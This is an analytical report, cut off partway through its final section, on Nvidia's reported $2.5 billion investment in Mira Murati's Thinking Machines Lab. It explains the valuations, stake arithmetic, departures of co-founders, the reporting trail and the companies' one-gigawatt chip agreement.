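# Nvidia's talks to invest $2.5 billion in Thinking Machines Lab, and its investments in its own customers

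## Thinking Machines Lab, Nvidia and how a funding round is priced

Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded the American artificial intelligence company Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. The company earns most of its money from Tinker, a service that customers use to adapt existing AI models to their own data and tasks. Nvidia designs the chips on which most AI developers train and run their models. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was seeking new money at a valuation of at least $40 billion. Nvidia would supply roughly half of a $5 billion to $6 billion round, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026).

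Nvidia would then own a larger part of a company that has agreed to install its systems. Nvidia has also backed OpenAI, Anthropic, the cloud company CoreWeave and the model developer Reflection AI. When a seller lends to its customers, provides guarantees for them or invests in their shares, this is called supplier financing. Critics of the AI deals call it circular financing, because the supplier's investment may return to it as sales.

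### From OpenAI to a $2 billion seed round

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024. By January 2025 she had recruited five co-founders, all of whom had worked there, and by February about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI. These counts come from *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. She announced the company that February. On its website, the company said it aimed to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". Outsiders knew little more than that in April, when Business Insider reported that she had doubled her fundraising target to $2 billion.

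A seed round is the first sizeable sum that a start-up raises from outside investors, usually when it has little more than a team and a plan. Garfinkle (2025), in *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round*, used figures from the data company PitchBook to show how unusual the target was. The largest seed deal of 2015 was $50 million, and the largest to close in the first months of 2025 was $200 million. There were precedents of about $1 billion or more. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024. The video service Quibi raised more than that before its launch, but it failed.

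Murati raised the $2 billion she was seeking. In June 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round and that Accel and Conviction Partners were among the other investors. Nvidia, its rival AMD and the networking company Cisco also invested. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, called the round the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history.

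### What the figures in a round mean

Bloomberg's headline has $10 billion and Fortune's has $12 billion. Both are right, because the first figure is the pre-money valuation and the second is the post-money valuation. The pre-money valuation is the value investors put on a company before they add their money, and the post-money valuation is that value plus the new money, here $2 billion. An investor's share is its investment divided by the post-money valuation, so the seed investors together bought 2/12 of the company, about 16.7%, and existing shareholders kept the remaining 83.3%. If $10 billion had been the post-money valuation, the same $2 billion would have bought 20%.

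The investors bought a sixth of the company. The $12 billion valuation comes from applying the price they paid to the whole company, including the five sixths that were not for sale.

Comparisons between rounds easily go wrong when they mix pre-money and post-money valuations. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* described the price under discussion in 2026 as a fourfold increase, which compares one pre-money figure with another. The Next Web called it more than three times the seed price because it compared the new $40 billion with the old post-money figure of $12 billion. The Next Web's ratio better shows how the seed investors have done. Their sixth of the company cost $2 billion and would be worth about $6.7 billion at the new price. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since any shares issued after the seed round dilute their stake, and Nvidia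 made a further investment of undisclosed size in March 2026.

The lead investor negotiates the price and terms of a round, and the other investors largely accept them. The lead need not invest the most money. Accel was the prospective lead in the 2026 talks, although about half the money would come from Nvidia. Andreessen Horowitz led the 2025 round, which gave Murati unusual voting power. According to documents sent to prospective investors and described by The Information, her board vote would equal all the other directors' votes plus one, so on a board with four other directors she would have five votes to their four. The Next Web wrote in September 2026 that she still had voting control over major corporate decisions. If so, Nvidia could not gain control of the board simply by buying more shares, and any power it has over the company would have to come from another source, such as the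 supply of chips.

A venture capital firm mostly invests money from outside institutions and individuals, called limited partners, and it keeps them informed about its holdings. The terms of the 2026 talks became known because Andreessen Horowitz had described them to its limited partners.

Annualised revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $25 million in a month has annualised revenue of $300 million, even if it has existed for only half a year. The method suits a fast-growing business, because last year's total would understate its present size. It also assumes that the next eleven months will match the last one, which is risky when customers can stop paying at the end of a project. Thinking Machines had annualised revenue of at least a few hundred million dollars by September 2026, according to the report that PYMNTS summarised,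 but no outside auditor has confirmed the figure.

No such figure existed at the time of the seed round, because the company had not yet released a product. Investors based the $10 billion valuation on the team and what it might build.

### The attempt at $50 billion

Within months of the seed round, the company was seeking up to $5 billion more at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, which relayed reporting by The Information. If $50 billion was the pre-money figure, new investors would have paid $5 billion for about 9% of the company, compared with the $2 billion that seed investors paid for almost 17%.

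The company had more to show than in July, but not four times as much. It had released Tinker to a restricted group of users in October 2025 and published research on training methods, and it was working on a consumer product, possibly a voice assistant. In January 2026, *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, an issue of Alex Heath's newsletter Sources, cited people close to the company who thought it lacked a clear product or business strategy. Heath added that the company had not been training its own foundation model (a large general-purpose model) during a year in which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all made notable gains. A writer at The Information said the start-up had "yet to prove why it deserves an expensive valuation".

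The talks never led to a deal. Murati's trouble raising the money seems to have started before the wave of resignations in January 2026, which The Next Web counts among the reasons the talks failed. Heath wrote on 15 January, the day after the best-known exits, that she had already been struggling to raise it for a couple of months.

There is some evidence that the stalled fundraising also helped to drive out senior researchers, whose exit then made fundraising harder still. Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, an unsigned repost of a news report and so a weaker source than the others, describes three who had grown deeply unhappy with the company's direction. The company was behind its rivals in releasing products and could not find investors at a $50 billion valuation. The three urged Murati to strike a deal with a larger company. Meta had discussed buying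 Thinking Machines, and Murati had grown closer to Anthropic's chief executive, but no deal followed. Fundraising trouble seems the most plausible explanation for the researchers' exit, though the evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom presumably had a side in the quarrel.

### Who left, and for where

Andrew Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave, joining Meta in October 2025, according to Heath (other reports say November). On 14 January 2026, Murati told an all-hands meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. During the meeting, co-founder Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz announced on the company's Slack that they were quitting, a person familiar with the matter told The Information. OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used machine-learning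 software PyTorch, replaced Zoph as chief technology officer, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported.

The two companies disagree about Zoph. According to The Information's source, Murati said she fired him for poor performance and conversations with competitors. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told her staff that Zoph had informed Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about his conduct. She also said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks".

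Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving by Thursday. That made five departures in a week, four of them to OpenAI, and some investors were "rattled", according to reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also mentioned frustration over the product plans, but thought the company had recently dealt with it, and suspected that Simo had seen a chance to damage a competitor's fundraising. Kahn and Goldman add that young AI labs share two handicaps. Their stock options look riskier than shares in Google or Meta, which employees can sell within months. They may also struggle to get enough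 chips, because the established labs buy so many that Nvidia gives them priority. In March 2026 Thinking Machines signed an agreement with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computing, which could directly ease any shortage of chips.

By the end of July, four of the six co-founders had left.

| Co-founder | Earlier work at OpenAI | Left Thinking Machines | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Still chief executive | |
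| John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Still chief scientist in September 2026 | |
| Andrew Tulloch | Senior technical staff | October 2025 | Meta |
| Barret Zoph | Vice president of research, post-training | January 2026 | OpenAI, later Google |
| Luke Metz | Senior technical staff | January 2026 | OpenAI, later Meta |
| Lilian Weng | Vice president of research, safety | July 2026 | OpenAI |

Unlike the others, Weng stepped down after months of illness, according to Ramesh's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (2026). OpenAI hired her shortly afterwards. OpenAI has since lost two of the people it won back in January. Zoph moved to Google, and Meta recruited Metz in August, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

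The company's headcount is more encouraging than its list of founders. Noles (2026), in *Mira Murati’s Startup Lands Huge Nvidia Chip Deal*, cites an Axios report, based on a source close to the company, that the staff grew from about 30 to roughly 120 in the year to March 2026. Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, an article about the new round on the Russian business site rb.ru, reports that a third of the team had left by November, some of them for Meta. Both reports can be true if the company was hiring quickly enough. An investor in 2026 would still be paying more than three times the seed price for a team that had lost most of its founders, but the business now has revenue, which it did not have when the seed investors bought in.

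### How large $2.5 billion is for Nvidia

Nvidia sells graphics processing units, chips that perform very many calculations at once. It increasingly sells them as complete data-centre systems that include networking and software. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, slightly more than double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or about 93% of revenue (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft and Google that run enormous clouds, were the largest group of buyers and accounted for $60.1 billion of that. The other $47.5 billion came from specialised AI clouds and from industrial and enterprise customers, a category that had almost tripled in a year, according to a summary of Nvidia's filing (secwatch.observer,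 *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter (Blackwood, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, 2026).

At that pace, Nvidia takes in $2.5 billion in revenue in about two days and earns that much profit in three and a half. In the same quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases, more than eleven times the proposed investment. If the investment became worthless, the loss would equal less than 4% of one quarter's net income. For Thinking Machines, $2.5 billion is more than it raised in its seed round, and several years of revenue at the rate it reported in September.

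## The September 2026 talks: reported terms and sources

### The first report and its revision

The Information broke the story on Thursday 3 September 2026. The first version of its article, which relied on one "person with knowledge of the fundraise", reported that Thinking Machines was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, and that Accel, already a shareholder, was in talks to lead. According to PYMNTS, the article also reported that Nvidia had discussed taking part and that Thinking Machines would spend the money on training models, renting computing infrastructure and hiring.

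The Information then revised its article to put the round at $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying roughly half, or $2.5 billion to $3 billion. The valuation and the prospective lead investor did not change. The revision seems to have come within hours, because The Next Web dates it to 3 September, the day before Tech Funding News published its analysis.

Many outlets kept repeating the first figure. TechCrunch had published it on the afternoon of 3 September, before the change, and RuntimeWire ran the same number that day. Tech Funding News based its whole analysis on $1 billion after the larger figure was out, and *Accel in talks to lead $1 billion funding round for Thinking Machines* (Sunil, 2026) did the same on the evening of 4 September. The Information's paywall may partly explain this. Its free summary had the $1 billion figure, so writers without a subscription were unlikely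 to notice that the text behind the paywall had changed.

The first version was technically correct, since a $6 billion round is also a round of at least $1 billion, and The Information's headline had "billions" in the plural. The error arose when other writers dropped "at least" and turned a minimum into an estimate. The main news in the revision was how much Nvidia might invest. The Next Web, which did the most to correct the record, made a smaller error when it wrote that the new version "names Nvidia", as if the old one had not. PYMNTS had already mentioned Nvidia in its summary of the $1 billion version.

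The other outlets took these terms from The Information, so their articles are not independent evidence. TechCrunch's own source put the company's annualised revenue at more than $100 million, while The Information reported at least a few hundred million. Both figures are minimums, so both can be true, but they put the price at very different multiples of revenue. A valuation of $40 billion is 400 times revenue of $100 million and about 133 times revenue of $300 million. The Next Web gave a range of 80 to 400 times, but the lower end assumes revenue of $500 million, which is a generous reading of "a few hundred million". The company had sought a valuation of $50 billion or more the year before. Amir Efrati, a reporter at The Information, thought the price was lower than the company had wanted but still high for such a young lab.

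### What a briefing to limited partners can establish

Efrati also explained on X that the detail came out after Andreessen Horowitz, which led the seed round, told its limited partners about the talks. The terms went from people who knew about the negotiation to Andreessen Horowitz, then to its limited partners, and then to the reporters through somebody who knew of the briefing. Efrati's remark doesn't make clear whether the "person with knowledge" behind the first version belonged to the same chain, so the $1 billion and $5–6 billion versions may rest on one source or two.

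Such a briefing is better evidence than ordinary deal gossip. Andreessen Horowitz had good reason to know about the round, because new shares would dilute its own, and lead investors in earlier rounds usually negotiate a right to advance notice of later ones and to buy into them. It also had good reason to be careful, because American securities law forbids a venture fund's manager from misleading the fund's investors on matters important to them, and limited partners who heard about a round that never existed would be less willing to invest with the firm again. It is therefore very likely that the talks were real and that the figures were under discussion when the firm described them.

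The briefing is much weaker evidence about what Nvidia had decided. No report names Andreessen Horowitz as a buyer in the new round, so its knowledge of Nvidia's plans was presumably second-hand, perhaps from Thinking Machines itself, which was trying to sell the shares. The firm also gains from a high price, because venture firms usually revalue a holding when a company sells new shares. A $40 billion valuation would let it report that its seed investment had more than tripled. This is no reason to think it invented anything, but it might have passed on the optimistic end of a range or treated a conversation with Nvidia as firmer than it was.

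A briefing during talks also cannot establish final terms. The Next Web stressed that nobody had signed anything. Until they sign, the investors can still change the amount and the price, or withdraw.

No party is known to have confirmed the figures in September. Park (2026), in *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $40B Valuation*, wrote on 5 September that Accel and Thinking Machines had not commented. That statement does not show what anyone had asked them, so it is weaker than a report that they refused to comment, and it is not a denial.

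The company's earlier rounds give some idea of how much its silence means. In June 2025, unnamed people told Bloomberg Law that Thinking Machines had raised close to $2 billion. A company spokesperson declined to comment, and the venture firms' representatives did not comment. The company announced the $2 billion itself the next month, Reuters reported. Reports of the attempt at $50 billion followed later that year, and that attempt failed. The reporting may well have been accurate both times, but accurate reports of a negotiation don't show whether it will succeed, and only one of these two did. The $5 billion round that Business Insider reported in November 2026 matches the bottom of the revised range.

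### The three investors

All three investors in the story already owned part of Thinking Machines.

| Investor | Earlier stake | Reported role in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Joined the 2025 seed round; made a "significant investment" in March 2026; neither amount public | About half of the new money, $2.5–3 billion |
| Accel | Joined the 2025 seed round; amount not public | In talks to lead; amount not reported |
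| Andreessen Horowitz | Led the 2025 seed round; amount not public | Described the talks to its limited partners; no report of a new investment |

The September reports don't identify who would supply the other $2.5 billion to $3 billion, roughly half of the money. Accel would presumably supply some of it, though as lead it need not supply much. The other seed investors are obvious candidates, though the reports don't name any of them as a buyer. Besides Cisco, AMD and Conviction Partners, they include the software company ServiceNow and the trading firm Jane Street, according to Reuters, and the venture firms GV and Lightspeed, according to Sunil.

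Accel was already a shareholder, which matters for the price. An outsider leading a round has no older shares to protect and wants to pay as little as possible. Accel has mixed interests, because a high price gives it fewer shares for its new money but also raises the stated value of the shares it bought in 2025 and reduces their dilution. Nvidia's interests are more mixed still, since it also hopes to sell chips to the company and might accept a price that a purely financial investor would refuse. The $40 billion figure is a reasonably good sign of what the shares are worth as an investment if Accel puts in a large part of the other half, but a weaker one if its part is small. The reports don't give the size of Accel's investment, which is probably the most useful number missing from them.

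### How much of the company Nvidia would get

A $5 billion round at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion gives a post-money valuation of $45 billion. If Nvidia supplies half of the money, its $2.5 billion buys about 5.6% of the company. In a $6 billion round, the post-money valuation is $46 billion, and Nvidia's half, $3 billion, buys about 6.5%.

These figures assume that Nvidia's money is part of the $5 billion to $6 billion. Park calls this unclear and describes Nvidia as "separately in discussions" to invest about $2.5 billion, which could mean that its money comes on top. Park's article is somewhat careless, though. It says Tinker launched alongside a model in July 2026, when customers had been using the service since the previous autumn. The Next Web's description of the revised report is much clearer and has Nvidia supplying about half of the round. Nvidia's share would be similar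 under either reading.

| Version | New money | Post-money valuation | All new shares | Nvidia's new shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, at its minimum | $1 billion | $41 billion | 2.4% | Part of the 2.4% |
| Revised version, low end | $5 billion | $45 billion | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Revised version, high end | $6 billion | $46 billion | 13.0% | 6.5% |
| $2.5 billion from Nvidia on top of $5 billion | $7.5 billion | $47.5 billion | 15.8% | 5.3% |
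| $2.5 billion from Nvidia on top of $6 billion | $8.5 billion | $48.5 billion | 17.5% | 5.2% |

The gap between the first version and the revised one is far larger. At $1 billion, all the new investors combined would have owned 2.4% of Thinking Machines. Even if Nvidia had supplied the whole sum, its new stake would have been less than half the size of the one in the revised report. The round would have been small, at a high price, and would have left the company short of money for its plans. RuntimeWire wrote that a billion dollars does not buy the gigawatt of computing that Thinking Machines had agreed in March to deploy. In the revised version, existing shareholders would give up between 11% and 13% of the company, about half of it to Nvidia, the company's chip supplier.

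The reported valuation is "at least" $40 billion, and a higher valuation would shrink all of these shares. At a valuation of $45 billion before the new money, Nvidia's $2.5 billion in a $5 billion round would buy 5%. So 5.6% and 6.5% are closer to upper limits than to central estimates, as long as Nvidia supplies no more than half of the round.

They also leave out what Nvidia already owns. The seed investors together bought about 16.7% of the company, and Nvidia's share was probably much smaller because many others took part. The stake from the March investment is harder to estimate. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) called the investment "significant" when it announced the chip agreement, but gave neither its size nor its price. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not provided terms either. Even if the size were known, the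 stake would depend on the price. An investment of $500 million would have bought 4% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, but only about 1.2% at $40 billion.

Nvidia's total stake, including any older shares, would be the value of those shares at the pre-money valuation plus its new investment, divided by the post-money valuation. If, for illustration, Nvidia owned 4% before the September round, that stake would be worth $1.6 billion at the new price. With $2.5 billion more, Nvidia would hold $4.1 billion of a $45 billion company, or 9.1%. With $3 billion more in the larger round, it would hold 10%. The undisclosed holdings could therefore add several percentage points to the stake from the reported deal.

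### Terms missing from the reports

Besides price and amount, an investment contract sets other terms that determine what the investor gets for its money. The September reports left out several of these terms, including four that directly affect what Nvidia's investment would mean.

The first is the class of share. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if someone buys the company at a low price. Suppose Nvidia invests $2.5 billion for 5.6% and another company later buys Thinking Machines for $10 billion. With ordinary shares, Nvidia would receive about $560 million. With the usual kind of preferred share, it would get back its full $2.5 billion, provided no other investor had to be paid first. An investor can reasonably pay more for shares with that protection than for ordinary shares. The $40 billion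 valuation applies the same price to both, so it may overstate what the whole company is worth.

Board rights are also missing from the reported terms. Murati's weighted vote, which The Information described in 2025, would grow with the board, so adding a director appointed by Nvidia would not let the board outvote her. Nvidia could still ask for a veto over particular decisions, such as a sale of the company. Investors often secure such vetoes through the terms of their shares rather than through the board. Nvidia could also ask for a board seat or an observer's place to see the company's plans. That access would be more useful to Nvidia than to most investors, because a supplier that knows how much computing a customer needs, and which other chips it is considering, has an advantage in their next price negotiation.

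No one reported whether Nvidia would pay all at once, either. Large investors sometimes promise a total and pay it in stages, each due when the company reaches a target. Nvidia's 2025 plan for OpenAI worked this way, with payments due as new computing capacity came into service. If the Thinking Machines deal has the same structure, $2.5 billion is a maximum, and the company might have received only a fraction of it when the first systems arrive in 2027. The calculations above would also change, since Nvidia would own 5.6% only after the last payment.

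Finally, it is unclear whether Nvidia's money is tied to the company's chip purchases. In its March announcement, Thinking Machines described the agreement to deploy Nvidia's systems and then added that Nvidia had "also" invested, "to support the company's long-term growth". It did not say whether either depended on the other. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that represented Thinking Machines, wrote that it had advised on "both the partnership and the investment" and called them "transactions". This wording suggests two sets of contracts, but it is weak evidence that they were independent, since lawyers can easily make one contract conditional on another and a single team handled both.

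There is even less evidence about Nvidia's reasons for the September investment. Nvidia might have negotiated in March for the right to join the next round, in which case the new investment would partly carry out that agreement. Or it might have made a new decision because it found the shares attractive at a $40 billion valuation. The reports are consistent with either explanation.

Some of the money would probably return to Nvidia even without such a clause, because one planned use of the round was renting computing infrastructure, and Thinking Machines has agreed to deploy Nvidia's systems. A contractual link would matter most if Thinking Machines wanted to switch suppliers, for example to AMD, a competing chipmaker that is also a shareholder. If the investment came without conditions, Thinking Machines could spend Nvidia's $2.5 billion on AMD's chips, subject to what it promised in March.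 If later payments depended on deploying Nvidia's systems, it could lose those payments by switching to AMD.

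## The $5 billion round led by Accel in November 2026

On Thursday 5 November 2026, two months after The Information's first story, Business Insider reported that Thinking Machines was close to securing $5 billion in a round led by Accel at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion. The fullest account of the article is Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), which is in Albanian. Murati is Albanian, and Albania's government invested in the company's seed round, according to *Thinking Machines*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

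Business Insider relied on several unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, Realiteti wrote. Some of them may also have talked to The Information, so the two stories aren't necessarily independent. Still, the two newsrooms reported the same price and lead investor two months apart, and the September detail had come through one venture firm's briefing. The $40 billion price and Accel's role are therefore better supported than they were in September.

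### Whether the round has closed

Investors and a company usually begin with a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding summary of the price and other main terms. Lawyers then draft the full contracts, and the parties sign them. At the closing, which can come weeks later, the investors pay and the company issues the shares.

Other outlets described the November round as being at different stages. The Chinese technology site 智东西 wrote in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) that the company was in talks, while Стаценко wrote that it was preparing to raise the money. Several Albanian items collected in fax.al's *Shqiptarja Mira Murati po ndërton një gjigant të AI* said the round was expected to close "this week", and one headline said Murati was already raising the $5 billion, though the text below it said she was only very close to doing so. These differences probably come from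 paraphrase and translation, since the outlets seem to have worked from the same article. "This week" could refer to either of two weeks, because Business Insider published on a Thursday and the Albanian items followed over the next few days.

A worse error appears in DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, which says the company itself announced the start of the round. The information came from Business Insider's unnamed sources. The mistake is easy to understand, because Thinking Machines did announce a new model, Inkling 2 Small, that day, and the item covers the model and the round in one paragraph. A notice under the item says an AI model generated it.

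By early December, none of Thinking Machines, Accel or Nvidia was known to have announced the round, and no outlet was known to have reported that it had closed. At the start of the month, Sacra's profile of Thinking Machines, which its staff had updated since 5 November, still listed total funding of $2 billion and a valuation of $12 billion. This is weak evidence that the round had not closed, because the profile omits Nvidia's March 2026 investment, which certainly took place.

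The round is best described as an advanced negotiation with no public outcome. It could still succeed after a month of silence, since the company took about as long to announce its seed round. A share purchase this large can also require a filing with the American competition authorities and a waiting period, typically 30 days, before the buyer may complete it. But the silence could also mean the talks failed, as the failed attempt at $50 billion ended without an announcement too. A completed round seems more likely than a collapse because several people described this one as nearly done, but nobody outside the negotiation can be sure.

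### Nvidia's share

Nvidia was to supply about half of the money, according to the September reports, but the November reports don't name it as a participant in the round. Realiteti doesn't mention Nvidia, and 智东西 names it only as an earlier investor. Nobody has confirmed the $2.5 billion investment, and nobody has reported that Nvidia reduced its contribution or withdrew.

The size of the round is a reason to think that Nvidia is still involved. In October 2026 Accel led a $750 million round for the AI cloud company Modal, joined by Kleiner Perkins and all of Modal's existing investors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*). The Thinking Machines round is almost seven times as large. Venture firms could perhaps fill it without Nvidia, in a market where OpenAI was raising $11 billion the same week (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B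 in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). But if Nvidia had dropped out, Accel would have had to replace about $2.5 billion in two months at an unchanged price, and people close to the deal would have had good reason to tell reporters about it.

Nvidia's stake depends heavily on its share of the $5 billion round. Investing $2.5 billion would buy the 5.6% implied in September, while $1 billion would buy only 2.2%. If Nvidia invested nothing, the new shares would dilute its existing stake by a ninth, so a 4% stake, for instance, would shrink to about 3.6%.

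### Why Accel might lead while Nvidia pays more

Venture capital firms routinely lead funding rounds. A chip company has less practice and would be in the awkward position of negotiating the price of shares with a customer while also negotiating the price of chips. Thinking Machines also has a reason to prefer Accel as the lead. Later investors would give much less weight to a valuation set by its chip supplier, since they would suspect that Nvidia had paid extra for the shares to win or keep the chip orders.

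That suspicion is reasonable. Suppose Thinking Machines is really worth $30 billion before the new money, and the investors pay as if it were worth $40 billion. Their $5 billion buys 11.1% of a company worth $35 billion with the new money, so their shares are worth about $3.9 billion. The existing shareholders gain the other $1.1 billion in value.

Nvidia would provide half of the round, so it would bear about $556 million of that loss. If it already owned 4% of the company, it would get back some $44 million as an existing shareholder, leaving a net loss of a little over $510 million. At the net profit margin of its most recent quarter, about 56%, Nvidia would recover this from roughly $900 million of additional sales, which is a small amount for a customer planning a gigawatt of computing.

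It matters whether Nvidia would have made the sales anyway. "GPUs are scarce," Modal's chief executive, Erik Bernhardsson, wrote in October, as Stanciuc reported. While they are, Nvidia can find another buyer for any chip that Thinking Machines doesn't take, so it gains little by overpaying for shares. It would be more tempted to overpay if it feared losing the order to AMD, or expected a glut of chips by the time it delivers.

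Accel has good reason to resist an inflated price. Unlike Nvidia, it has no chips to sell. A high price would raise the value of its older shares, but probably not by enough to make up for overpaying. Accel would bear the overpayment in proportion to its share of the new money and gain in proportion to its share of the old company. If it owned 3% before the round, it would profit from overpaying only if it supplied less than 3% of the $5 billion, or $150 million. A lead investor in a round of this size would probably put in more than that. Accel's older stake can't be very large, because all the seed investors together bought only a sixth of the company.

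Having an outside investor set the price therefore gives the other investors some assurance that the price makes sense without the chip sales. It also helps Nvidia answer the charge of circular financing, since Nvidia can say it paid the same price as a venture firm.

This assurance is limited because Accel presumably knew, when it accepted the $40 billion valuation, that Nvidia was likely to supply half of the money. A lab is worth more with a committed chip supplier and $5 billion in cash than without them, so Accel may have judged the price fair only because Nvidia was taking part. It is also unclear who proposed the valuation first. If Nvidia had already indicated that it would invest at $40 billion, Accel had little room to negotiate a lower price, and its decision to lead the round would add little evidence that the price was fair.

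### The price as a multiple of revenue

Based on the September estimates of annualised revenue, the price is roughly 133 to 400 times revenue, or 80 times on a generous reading. These multiples use the pre-money valuation because the post-money figure includes $5 billion in cash that has not yet earned anything. The revenue estimates are two months older than the November price, so the multiples could be somewhat lower if revenue grew quickly in that time.

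Modal is the most useful comparison. It rents out computing power on graphics chips and adds its own software, which is close to what Thinking Machines does with Tinker. It also plans to launch more products for training and fine-tuning. Accel led both companies' rounds within about a month. Modal has more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so its $15.75 billion valuation is less than 16 times revenue, according to Stanciuc's figures.

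| Annualised revenue of Thinking Machines | Multiple at $40 billion | Value at Modal's multiple | Remainder of the $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 400 | $1.6 billion | $38.4 billion |
| $300 million | 133 | $4.7 billion | $35.3 billion |
| $500 million | 80 | $7.9 billion | $32.1 billion |

At Modal's multiple, the present business is worth only about a fifth of the price, even on the generous reading. Investors are paying the rest for faster growth, the models that Thinking Machines might build, or Murati and her team.

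Investors do pay large sums for research alone. The robotics lab Physical Intelligence was in talks in October to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Without revenue, the lab has no revenue multiple to compare. But if investors would value a well-regarded lab with no revenue at $20 billion, then only the other $20 billion of the Thinking Machines price has to come from its business, which is 67 times revenue of $300 million. The comparison is crude, because robotics is a different field and those talks might have failed too.

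### The case for the price and the case against it

The best argument for the $40 billion valuation is how fast Thinking Machines has grown. Tinker became generally available only in December 2025, The Next Web noted, so the company went from almost no sales to an annualised rate of at least $100 million in about nine months. Bernhardsson said that Modal's business had grown more than fifteenfold in a year. For a $40 billion valuation to match Modal's ratio of valuation to revenue, Thinking Machines would need revenue of about $2.5 billion. At Modal's rate of growth, it would reach that in less than ten months from $300 million, or in a little over fourteen months from $100 million.

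In November 2025, the company was discussing a valuation as high as $60 billion, according to PYMNTS. The new round would value it at a third less than that, although it now has customers and its latest model was set to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China.

A sceptic can answer that the 2025 price was wrong and that no one paid it, but the rest of the market has risen since. Modal's valuation more than tripled between May and October. Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, was considering a round at $70 billion to $80 billion in late October, up from $48 billion in September (Dina (2026), *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation*, citing Business Insider). Over the same weeks, the reported price of Thinking Machines went from "at least" $40 billion to $40 billion. The parties may have agreed on the price early and spent the autumn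 on paperwork, but if other investors had been competing hard for the shares, the price would probably have risen.

The quality of the revenue is a more serious problem. A dollar of it is worth less than a dollar from a software company whose customers are tied in and cost little to serve. Tinker's customers pay for what they use, and many of them train open-weight models that they can download and run elsewhere. Sacra points out that the company's economics depend on charging enough to cover chips and technical staff, even though customers can switch providers. Modal will be one alternative if its plans for fine-tuning work out.

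Investors would also have little power to change the company's direction if things went badly, because Murati controls the board's major decisions. The Next Web described the investment as buying her judgement "with limited recourse". After the past year's departures, they would be relying on her judgement more than investors did in 2025.

How much the company must grow depends on the return an investor wants. For a venture firm to earn 25% a year over five years, the company, worth $45 billion after the round, would have to be worth about $137 billion in late 2031, or more if it issues further shares before then. If investors at that point value such a company at ten times its revenue, it would need annual revenue of $13.7 billion. To reach that in five years, revenue would have to more than double every year if it starts at $300 million, or grow about 2.7-fold every year if it starts at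 $100 million.

Several AI companies have grown faster than that for a year or two, but five years is a long time to keep it up when customers can leave so easily. If revenue is $300 million or more and still growing several-fold a year, $40 billion is an aggressive price that a careful investor could defend. If revenue is $100 million, that price is hard to justify from Tinker alone, and the investors would mainly be betting that Thinking Machines can build much better models than it has so far.

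## The one-gigawatt agreement of March 2026

On 10 March 2026, half a year before the reports of a new funding round, Thinking Machines and Nvidia announced a multi-year partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, the generation of Nvidia hardware that follows Blackwell. Data centres with a gigawatt of capacity draw roughly as much power as 750,000 American homes. Thinking Machines had released only one product at the time, and Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* called a gigawatt "a threshold only the largest AI labs have approached".

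### Commitments and targets

Nvidia's investment is the most definite part of the announcement because the companies described it in the past tense. They called it "significant", but both declined to tell Axios how large the stake was.

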